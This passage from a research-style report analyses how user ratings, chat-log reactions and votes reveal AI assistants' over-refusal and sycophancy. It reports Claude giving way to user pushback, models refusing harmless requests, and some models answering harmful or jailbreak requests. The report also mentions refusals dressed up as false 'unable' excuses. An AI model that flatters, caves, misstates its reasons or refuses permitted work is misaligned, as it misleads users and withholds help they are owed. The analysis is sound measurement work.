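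The gradual rise is good evidence that a sudden fault was not the only cause. It is weaker evidence that the new models played no part, since people may take months to discover that an assistant is pleasant to confide in. Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude distorted users' view of reality, so the idea that each new model simply flatters people more does not explain the rise well.

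The team also looked for signs that users were drawn to disempowering conversations by comparing each topic's monthly popularity with the flagged share within that topic. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence, because any two series with steady trends will be strongly correlated whether or not one affects the other. Over about 14 months, personal topics grew, software shrank and flagged shares rose. The team also notes that the positive correlations could appear even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

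### Newer rates from a random sample

Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) avoids the bias that comes from users choosing whether to rate. It started with a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. It then used a classifier to check whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by giving undeserved praise or abandoning a sound position under pressure.

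| Conversations seeking personal guidance | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| User did not push back | 9% |
| User pushed back | 18% |

These rates cannot show whether the 2025 trend continued, because they measure sycophancy rather than disempowerment potential and the sample does not consist of rated conversations. They do confirm that the problem is concentrated in a few personal topics, so it barely affects an average over all traffic.

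Anthropic found sycophancy twice as often in conversations where users pushed back, which should worry anyone who relies on users to correct the assistant. Pushback is implicit feedback that something is wrong, but some of these users were objecting to a fair answer that they didn't want to hear. If Claude then gives way, the user may be satisfied with a worse answer, and a thumbs-up would show only that the user was satisfied.

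Anthropic made better use of the thumbs data in the same study by collecting guidance conversations that users had shared by pressing either button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a newer model, as if that model had written the earlier replies, and graded the next reply. Because the conversations stay the same, a change in the user mix cannot affect the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other areas of guidance. Anthropic had added training on artificial relationship conversations, but it had changed many other things between the two models and does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from that training.

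## Public chat logs: what users praise and what they complain about

Anthropic's study of Claude left out users with malicious intent, and outsiders cannot read the conversations it used. Researchers can see how such users react to an assistant in two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Neither includes thumbs ratings, so researchers have to infer users' opinions from their next messages. Some users praised answers to requests that the assistant should have declined, and some complained about correct refusals. But refusals were rare in these logs, and most complaints were about other things.

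### Who the users were

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of a million conversations from a free website where people could chat with one model or compare two side by side. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave anyone free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
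| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024, later extended to July 2025 |
| Models | 25, about half of conversations with Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the original release |
| Account needed | No | No |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.1% | 6.1% |

Most LMSYS users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, according to Zheng and colleagues. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

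WildChat's users came for free access, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make from a registered account. Almost 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. WildChat's evidence about unsafe answers therefore probably concerns erotica far more than poisons or malware.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer product. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and much of WildChat's later traffic looked automated, with prompts built from identical templates. Nearly 95% of WildChat users had only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), so the logs are of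 little use for studying slow changes, such as people growing tired of flattery.

The models were also unlike today's. In LMSYS conversations where OpenAI's moderation tool flagged something the user wrote, Vicuna-13B produced a flagged reply about 85% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to be safe. Refusals are rare in this collection partly because Vicuna-13B, its most popular model, seldom refused.

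### What users praised

Liu and colleagues looked for implicit feedback in both collections. They divided it into praise and four kinds of complaint.

| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" |
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant a house to rent, not to buy" |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong" |
| Correcting the error | "That's wrong, the capital is Canberra" |
| Asking for clarification or missing detail | "Which of these is cheapest?" |

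They first labelled 109 conversations by hand, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, checking every user message after the opening one. Complaints were common, especially later in a conversation, and praise was rare.

For a larger comparison, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find feedback. From each collection they took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to a complaint and 1,000 at random, then scored the requests with a tool that detects toxic language. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have declined.

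One would expect this pattern if users approve of under-refusal, but the toxicity scores alone are weak evidence that they do, because a polite question about poisoning somebody may score low and a harmless request to translate a hateful letter may score high. The researchers' own reading is more direct evidence, although they don't report how many praised answers were unsafe.

Many of the praised LMSYS requests were attempts at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Users praised the model to encourage it to go further, rather than in reaction to its answer. A rise in this kind of praise may mean that more people are trying to manipulate the assistant and that it is complying more often.

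### Few complaints followed a refusal

Liu and colleagues grouped similar replies and looked for groups that declined the request. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat. These shares hardly differed between replies that users praised, replies they complained about and randomly chosen replies. They concluded that people mostly complain about poor answers.

The low number of refusals supports this conclusion well. If 25 out of 1,000 criticised replies were refusals, the other 975 complaints must have had another cause. It is much less certain that a refusal is no more likely than an ordinary answer to draw a complaint. Each LMSYS group had about 25 refusals and each WildChat group had fewer than 10, so chance alone could hide a sizeable difference. The selection of the groups could hide an even larger one, because GPT-4o-mini was bad at recognising feedback.

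### How well a model detects feedback

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their hand labels. Of the messages it marked as feedback, 61% contained some (its precision). It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback (its recall). The full results, scaled to 1,000 messages, are worse than you would expect from these two figures.

| | Contains feedback | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
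| Model marks it as feedback | 241 | 153 |
| Model does not | 431 | 175 |

About 67% of the messages contained feedback, so marking messages at random would have given a precision of about 67%. The model marked 36% of the messages that contained feedback and 47% of those that did not.

An operator might hope to use such a detector anyway, on the grounds that constant errors cancel out when one compares this week with last week. Let *p* be the true share of messages that contain feedback, *r* the share of those that the model marks, and *f* the share of other messages that it marks by mistake. Then

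measured share = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*

If *r* and *f* stay constant, the measured share rises and falls with the true share only when *r* is larger than *f*. With *r* at 36% and *f* at 47%, a rise in real feedback from 50% to 60% of messages would lower the measured share from about 41% to 40%. The test covered only a few hundred messages, so the real relationship between the two shares might be closer to zero. Either way, a chart built on this detector would be nearly useless. Both rates are also unlikely to stay constant when the mix of users changes, because programmers and novelists complain in different ways.

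When Liu and colleagues scored praise and complaints separately, the model found 58% of complaints, but only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints, and only 26% of those it marked as praise were praise. These results imply that only about a quarter of messages contained feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the other results, so all the figures should be treated as approximate.

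Errors of this size would make a difference in refusal rates harder to detect. Suppose refusals make up 5% of the replies that draw real complaints and 2.5% of all others. If only 30% of the "complaint" group are real complaints, refusals will make up about 3.3% of the group. In a group of 1,000 replies, that is about 33 refusals instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The toxicity comparison has the same problem, so the real difference between praised and random requests may be larger than Liu and colleagues measured.

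Newer models may help, but dissatisfied users often don't show it in what they write. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 824 messages from ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had said which replies dissatisfied them. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, replied only "SHORTER". Each detector's score was its precision averaged from its most confident guesses to its least confident. Random guessing would score 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 did worse when it also saw the assistant's previous reply, possibly because it mistook an ordinary change of subject for annoyance.

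When a user leaves after a refusal, there is no reply for a detector to analyze. *RAW* (2026) instead estimates how refusals affect whether people continue.

### Complaints about correct refusals

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to train a reward model, which scores replies for use in training. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They checked 200 of the messages and found that the model's positive and negative labels were usually correct.

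These shares depend heavily on the definition of feedback. Peng and colleagues told the model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly expressed an opinion. Liu and colleagues counted requests for missing detail as complaints, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they labelled from WildChat. The sample is tiny, but an operator could change the measured complaint rate several-fold by rewriting the detector's instructions, even if the assistant and its users stayed the same.

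Peng and colleagues read the negative messages and noticed that some users were objecting to correct refusals. A reward model trained on those complaints would learn to give justified refusals low scores, as Meta's predictor of hearts did. The researchers therefore gave gpt-oss-120b each criticised reply and the request, and asked whether the assistant had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both were true, they treated the refusal as justified and corrected the label.

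This filter made about 572 corrections in a dataset of 186,000 examples. The researchers then compared a reward model trained with the corrections to one trained without them by checking how often each gave the better reply in a pair the higher score.

| Test | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

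Peng and colleagues emphasise that, without the filter, the reward model usually scored answering a harmful request above refusing it. Training with the filter, which corrects complaints about refusals, made this error less common. But the reward model then scored a refusal above a helpful answer for 28% of the harmless requests, up from 3%. Accuracy averaged over the two tests still rose from about 63% to 81%.

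The 572 corrections are less than 1% of the negative examples, on a rough calculation from the paper's figures. The true share in WildChat may be higher. Ma, Gero and colleagues note in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) that a public release of the extended collection leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. If Peng and colleagues used that release, their data lacked many of the requests most likely to be correctly refused.

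To apply the filter, a person or a model must decide whether each request was harmful, a judgement that a label-free signal is supposed to avoid. With this step, the signal depends on a safety classifier, which will struggle most with dual-use requests. The data already contained some labels before filtering, because the instructions for sorting feedback allowed the model to classify an unclear message by judging the quality of the assistant's reply.

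The filter also checks complaints about refusals but not praise for unsafe answers, so a user's thanks for something the assistant should have withheld would still count as evidence of a good reply.

### What a rise in complaints or praise could mean

An increase in over-refusal is hard to detect from the complaint rate, mainly because users complain about so many other things. Suppose 100,000 replies receive a follow-up message, 17,000 of those messages are complaints, and 500 of the replies are wrong refusals. If wrong refusals doubled and every additional one led to a complaint, the complaint rate would rise only from 17% to 17.5%. A slight decline in the quality of the assistant's code could cause the same increase.

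Counting only complaints that follow a refusal would remove most of this noise. A sharp rise in these complaints would be a good reason to investigate, but it could mean either that the assistant was refusing more harmless requests or that more people were making harmful ones. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out which.

If an assistant stopped refusing harmful requests, complaints about justified refusals would disappear, and the complaint rate would fall slightly. Complaints of this kind are rare, so an operator would probably not notice the drop, and one who did might mistake it for an improvement.

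Praise is so rare that a small group of users can change how often it appears. If praise makes up 1% of follow-ups, the same 100,000 replies would receive 1,000 messages of praise. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent one jailbreak prompt, called "Narotica", 3,903 times, and that it produced a flagged reply 62% of the time. If a similar group found a jailbreak that worked and sent 300 grateful messages, praise would rise by 30%. A better model or an influx of polite users could produce the same increase.

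Praise is rare enough that reading it is practical. An operator could select the praise that follows requests flagged by a moderation tool and have a reviewer check the assistant's answers. This would uncover some unsafe answers that complaints never would, but it could not show how common they were, because most satisfied users say nothing.

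## How people rate refusals, whether justified or not

Public chat logs contain too few refusals to show how strongly people object to them. Votes between rival models and controlled experiments give better evidence because people in them rated refusals directly. They disliked being refused, but they disliked unjustified refusals only slightly more than justified ones. The wording of a refusal mattered at least as much as whether it was justified. A bad rating is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant was wrong to refuse.

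### Ethical refusals lost more votes than technical ones

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, visitors compare two models' replies to the same request and pick one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, excluding longer conversations in which users might have been trying to talk a model out of its refusal. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted replies it had not seen into five categories with 88% accuracy.

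A refusal is ethical if the model declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and technical if it declines because it lacks the ability or the information, for example when someone asks for the current price of gold. If a reply gave both kinds of reason, Pasch counted it as an ethical refusal. In a disclaimer, the model mentions one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

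| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

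Pasch suggests that people accept a missing ability as a limit of the software, but feel judged when a model calls their request inappropriate. The two kinds of refusal also follow different requests, which could explain some of the gap. A voter who notices that one model invented a live gold price has a good reason to prefer the model that said it didn't have one, but a voter who wanted a cruel joke has no such reason to prefer a refusal over the model that wrote the joke. The votes therefore don't show that a model could double its wins by claiming to be unable to do what it is unwilling to do. If it could, training on ratings would reward false excuses.

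A vote between two models' responses is also a harsher test of a refusal than a thumbs rating, because the voter sees what the other model wrote, whereas someone using an ordinary assistant sees only the refusal. AI judges were more lenient than people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama 3 70B.

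### Voters were a little more forgiving on sensitive requests

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every request that had led to an ethical refusal, to see whether voters accepted refusals more readily when there was a good reason for them. The tool flagged 30% of these requests.

| Request | Number | Refusal won | Refusal lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
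| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged for illegal activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged for hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Flagged for violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Flagged for sexual content | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

Refusals of flagged requests won 4 percentage points more often and lost 12 points less often than refusals of other requests. The sample is large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, so votes contain some information about whether a refusal was justified.

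A bad rating is weak evidence that a refusal was a mistake. Suppose an operator treats every refusal of an unflagged request as wrong and every refusal of a flagged one as right. Before looking at the votes, the operator would expect 70% of refusals to be wrong. Among refusals that lost their comparison with another response, about 75% are wrong, so a bad rating raises the estimated chance of a mistake by only about 5 percentage points.

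Even that may overstate how much more readily voters accept refusals of sensitive requests, because the other model probably refused flagged requests more often too. When both models refuse, a refusal doesn't have to compete with an answer. Suppose that an ethical refusal wins 4% of the time against an answer and 16% of the time against another refusal, whether or not the request is sensitive. If the other model refuses 25% of unflagged requests and 58% of flagged ones, refusals will win 7% and 11% of comparisons, as in the table. Pasch's comparison does not correct for whether the other model refused, although the high share of ties on illegal activity suggests that both models often did.

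The moderation tool's flags are also only a rough guide to which refusals were right. Many unflagged requests were for things like light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game, but the tool can miss harmful requests, and it may flag a request as violent when someone only wanted a gory story. Refusals of violent and sexual requests were rated slightly lower than refusals of unflagged ones. If an assistant began to receive fewer requests for violent fiction and more for help with crimes, the ratings of its refusals would probably improve even if the model stayed the same.

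### Style mattered more than the user's motive

Experiments can separate the effect of a refusal's style from that of its correctness, because the researchers decide who gets which reply. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies, 3,840 in all. Every participant received a neutral question and a motive for asking it. One question was how companies usually prevent network intrusions. In the harmless version, the participant was an IT specialist protecting an employer, and in the malicious version, someone planning to break in.

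For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse, so every refusal was a mistake. The refusals came in four styles, and participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7.

| Style | What the reply does | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives everything the user asked for | 5.5 | 2.3 |
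| Partial answer | Gives general information, without admitting that it is holding back | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by about 2.9 points, while a partial answer raised it by only 1.1. Ratings of how disturbed people felt by the reply rose 1.6 points for a refusal and 0.3 for a partial answer.

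To compare the influence of style and motive, Zheng and colleagues used eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor accounts for. In its simplest form,

eta squared = variation between the group averages ÷ total variation

where variation means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Suppose two refusals get ratings of 2 and 4, and two answers get 5 and 7. The group averages are 3 and 6, and the overall average is 4.5. The variation between the groups is 4 × 1.5² = 9, the total is 13, and eta squared is about 0.69. If the groups had the same average, it would be 0.

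The reply's style accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants judged it to be (η² = 0.219), and the user's motive for 0.04% (η² = 0.0004).

This contrast is smaller than it looks. "Style" here includes full answers, so some of the 22% reflects the difference between answering and refusing rather than the wording of refusals. The tiny figure for motive also understates its effect, because a malicious motive should make a refusal more appropriate and an answer less appropriate, and these effects partly cancel out. Whether the reply suited the motive is a better measure of correctness. It had an eta squared of 0.013, or 1.3% of the variation, still far less than style.

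The regression results also show how satisfied participants were with justified and unjustified refusals of each style. The table gives the difference in satisfaction compared with a full answer to a harmless request, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Style | Right refusal (malicious motive) | Wrong refusal (harmless motive) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.3 | −3.9 |
| Explained refusal | −2.5 | −3.2 |
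| Redirection | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Partial answer | −1.6 | −1.6 |

These figures are sums of the paper's coefficients. The paper concludes that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but it considers some of those coefficients in isolation, and the totals suggest that these people reacted less badly than others.

Participants were less satisfied with wrong refusals than with right ones, by 0.6 to 0.7 points, for both direct and explained refusals. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction by slightly more than that, so participants were about as satisfied with a wrong refusal that was explained as with a right one that wasn't. For partial answers, correctness made no difference to satisfaction, so ratings of these replies would not help an operator find mistakes.

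Participants rated full answers to malicious requests only 0.3 points below full answers to harmless ones, and far above any refusal. They even considered the answers to malicious requests more ethically appropriate than justified refusals. However, the questions were mild. In one case, someone planning an anti-vaccine speech asked how vaccines work. Many people would say that a chatbot should answer this whoever is asking, and the researchers had checked that no reply contained harmful content. The participants were also playing a part. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how real criminals would rate an assistant, or how anyone would rate the refusal of an openly dangerous request.

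### People preferred a false answer to none

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied technical refusals in an experiment published in September 2026. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately false, and some were refusals. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

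- no refusals
- 2 refusals in 18 replies, without explanations
- 2 refusals in 18 replies, with explanations
- 4 refusals in 18 replies, without explanations
- 4 refusals in 18 replies, with explanations

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, so failure to notice the errors doesn't fully explain why refusals came last. Many apparently preferred a doubtful answer to none. False answers are a different problem from unsafe ones, but in both cases users may give the better rating to the reply that the operator least wants.

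The explanations were short. The model added either that it had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

| Frequency of refusals | Satisfaction without explanation | Satisfaction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were infrequent, but when refusals were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. An operator who adds explanations may therefore see ratings improve at first, then lose most of the benefit if refusals become more common. Without explanations, satisfaction with each refusal was so low that doubling the number of refusals made no difference.

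Participants' overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly among the five conditions. A survey of people's overall opinion of an assistant could therefore miss a doubling of wrong refusals, even though people disliked each one. But participants spent only about 17 minutes on questions that someone else had chosen. People whose assistant keeps refusing to help with their job would probably be less patient.

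### Fewer complaints without better decisions

Developers can reword a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 recent models. Some refusals cited a lack of ability and others cited the company's rules, but most models usually gave an ethical reason, the kind of refusal that did worst on Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues warn that moralising refusals may shame or provoke people, so developers have good reasons to reword them.

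Rewording can have a large effect on votes. Pasch found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, while those one standard deviation more similar to the user's request won 1.6 points more often. The effect of length is more than twice the 4-point difference between flagged and unflagged requests, although one standard deviation may be a large increase for refusals, which tend to be short. Longer refusals may also have contained useful alternatives, so the gain may not have come from phrasing alone.

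Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations and refuses 2,000 of them, and that 1,600 of these refusals are justified and 400 are not. When the assistant refuses bluntly, users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the justified refusals and 6% of the unjustified ones. After an update, it explains its refusals politely, and these rates fall to 3% and 3.5%.

| | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Thumbs-down on refusals |
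|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt wording | 1,600 | 400 | 104 |
| Polite wording, same decisions | 1,600 | 400 | 62 |
| Polite wording, more wrong refusals | 1,600 | 1,400 | 97 |

In the second row, complaints fall by 40% although the model refuses the same requests. In the third row, the update also makes the model wrongly refuse 1,000 more people, but it still gets fewer complaints than before the update. Conversely, a model that became curt could wrongly appear to have started refusing too much.

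In the third row, the refusal rate would rise from 2% to 3%, which would reveal the problem. But if the update replaced refusals with the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, a search for refusal phrases would miss these answers. The measured refusal rate would fall and ratings would improve, even though users still didn't get what they had asked for.

### Comparing refusals with the same wording and topic

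Ratings might be more informative if an operator compared only refusals with similar wording on similar topics, rather than relying on crude averages. There is some support for this. When Pasch held length, similarity to the request and the choice of models fixed, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 points and a technical refusal by 21, so people object to the refusal itself as well as to curt phrasing. Pasch didn't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, but Zheng and colleagues did in their experiment, and found that unjustified direct refusals scored about 0.7 points lower than justified ones.

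A language model can sort refusals by their wording. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 77 refusals that people had already labelled, and it correctly identified the stated reason in 72. It agreed with people less often, 83% of the time, on whether the reply gave a useful alternative.

The operator would then need many ratings. If the share of direct refusals that are wrong doubles from 20% to 40%, and users rate wrong refusals 0.7 points lower than right ones, average satisfaction falls by only 0.14 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the operator needs roughly 1,800 rated refusals before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If users rate 2% of refusals, that means about 90,000 refusals in each period. The largest companies have that many, but a small business running its own assistant probably does not. The operator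 may need even more ratings if it uses a thumbs button, because the button records less detail than a seven-point scale and the people who press it are self-selected.

If an update rewords every refusal, there are no refusals in the old style left to compare with. The operator can first A/B test the new wording while keeping the decisions about what to refuse the same, and change those decisions later. Any further fall in ratings after that second change can't be due to the wording.

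A fall in ratings within a topic could still be due to a change in who is asking. If more students and fewer criminals start asking about computer security, a model with unchanged rules will wrongly refuse more people, and ratings within that topic will fall. An operator who blamed the latest update for this rise in over-refusal would be mistaken.

Ratings of refusals can reveal only over-refusal, however carefully an operator sorts them, because there is no refusal to rate when the assistant answers a request it should have refused. The operator would have to look for a drop in the ratings of answers, and in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a malicious motive lowered satisfaction with a full answer by just 0.3 points.

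## What users do after a refusal: leaving, retrying and regenerating

Few users rate a refusal, but all of them then leave, reword the request, change the subject or ask for another reply. With several models, a refusal made users less likely to continue the conversation. But users also leave because a reply was slow or answered their question, and some who stay keep asking for something the model was right to refuse.

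### Why refused users leave more often

In 2023, visitors to the LMSYS website could try several models, including Koala-13b. Users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message when Koala-13b refused a risky request than when it answered one. In *RAW*, Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics estimates that the refusals caused only about 3 of those points. Most of the gap arose because people who send risky requests tend to continue less whatever reply they get, and the model refused those requests most often.

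Refused users can be more likely to leave than other users even when no refusal drives anyone away. Suppose 1,000 people ask for explicit stories and 1,000 ask for help with a crime novel. Whatever the model replies, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second send another message. If the model refuses 800 requests for explicit stories and 100 from novelists, about 24% of the refused users continue, compared with 53% of the others.

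An A/B test would avoid the problem, but the operator would have to answer risky requests on purpose. Companies that build on another company's model usually can't run one, because they don't control what the model refuses.

### A natural experiment in the logs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. If chance alone made the difference, the two users are as comparable as if an experimenter had assigned them at random. Kireyev looked for such cases in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and recorded three things about each conversation:

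- *T* is 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't.
- *Y* is 1 if the user then sends another message, which is the third message in the conversation, and 0 if not.
- *X* describes the request. It consists of 1,024 numbers that represent the text's meaning and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool.

The quantity to estimate is

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1]

Here *Y*(1) is what the user would do after a refusal and *Y*(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. E means the average, and the condition *T* = 1 limits it to conversations in which the model refused. If 15% of refused users continued, and 28% of them would have continued after an answer, the effect is −13 percentage points. The 28% has to be estimated from similar requests that the model answered, because the log doesn't record what refused users would have done after an answer.

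The simplest method, matching, pairs each refused request with an answered one that has nearly the same meaning and risk score, then compares how often users continued after each. Refusals without a close match drop out. A cruder version matches on the risk score alone, so it can pair requests about unrelated subjects.

Kireyev's main method, called doubly robust estimation, uses every conversation:

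1. Train a model on the answered conversations to predict how likely a user is to continue after an answer, given the request. Call this prediction *m*.
2. Train another model to predict how likely the assistant is to refuse the request. Call this *e*.
3. For each refused conversation, subtract *m* from what the user actually did.
4. Measure how far *m* was off in the answered conversations, giving most weight to requests that the assistant was likely to refuse, and correct the result for that error.

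With *n* refused conversations, the estimate is

effect = (1/*n*) × [ sum over refused of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered of (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*) ]

Given enough data, the estimate is right if either of the two prediction models is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

In one of Kireyev's examples, ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo open with the same request for an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once. One refused user left. The predicted chance of that user continuing after an answer was 29%, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the sum. The user who got an answer also left, and the predicted chance of that user continuing was 37%. With a refusal chance of about 50%, this conversation has a weight of about 1 and adds +0.37, because it suggests that the predictions were too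 high. The two predictions differ for identical text because each comes from a model trained without the conversation it predicts.

### What a hidden difference could do

All of this assumes that, among similar requests, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. The assumption would fail if the numbers in *X* did not capture some wording that makes the model refuse and is also typical of stubborn users.

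Nobody can test for a hidden difference directly, but the sensitivity check in *RAW* shows how strong one would have to be before the result could be due to chance. It gives that strength as the factor by which the hidden difference would have to multiply the odds of a refusal within a matched pair. A factor of 3 would raise a 50% chance of refusal to 75%. For six of the 13 precise estimates, the factor would have to be greater than 3.

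The check applies to the matched comparisons and not to the doubly robust estimates, so that result is less reassuring than it sounds. One of the six is GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, with a factor of 4.9. Matching on the risk score alone put its loss at 13 points, whereas the doubly robust method put it at 1. A comparison can pass the check and still be badly wrong because the requests were different. The evidence is better for three of the significant losses (GPT-4 from March 2023, GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023 and GPT-4o in general traffic), where the factor exceeded 3 and the requests were closely matched.

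### How many users a refusal drove away

Kireyev studied 15 models that served users between 2023 and 2025, four of them in two sets of conversations, which gave 19 estimates. Thirteen were precise enough to use, and seven showed a significant loss of 2.9 to 17.4 points. The two middle columns below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Would continue after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Difference in points (95% interval) |
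|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | 28% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, risky traffic | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

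For the two oldest GPT-4 models, a refusal roughly halved the chance that the user would continue the conversation. When a different classifier identified the refusals, every drop in continuation except Vicuna-13b's remained statistically significant, though the confidence intervals do not account for repeat users.

The other six estimates could not be distinguished from zero, but that doesn't mean users were indifferent to refusals. GPT-4.1-mini's estimate was precise, at −0.2 points, but the paper's figures imply that only about 2% of its users would have continued after an answer, so refusals could hardly reduce that share. So few may have continued partly because of automated traffic, which Hicke and Tomlinson suspected in the later WildChat logs. Koala-13b's loss of 3.1 points was not significant either, but matching on near-identical requests gave a loss of 10.6 points. Depending on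 which estimate is used, confounding explains between about half and most of the raw gap of 21 points.

Kireyev takes the two GPT-4o results as a sign that the effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. That is plausible, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it. The intervals overlap, and the gap could be due to chance. Both estimates also cover only requests with a risk score above 0.01, so the "general traffic" estimate does not describe ordinary traffic. Fewer people in the risky set would have continued without a refusal. As a share of those who would have continued, the losses were about 42% and 29%, a smaller contrast than 7.6 against 2.9.

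The method also works badly on strict models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests. Many of these refusals were so predictable that there were few similar answered requests to compare them with, and the estimate for this model was too imprecise to use. Logs may therefore be least informative for operators who worry that their assistant refuses too much.

### Refusals of both kinds look the same

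These estimates do not separate justified refusals from unjustified ones. The risk threshold also leaves out most plainly harmless requests, so a refusal to explain how to kill a frozen process might never enter the data.

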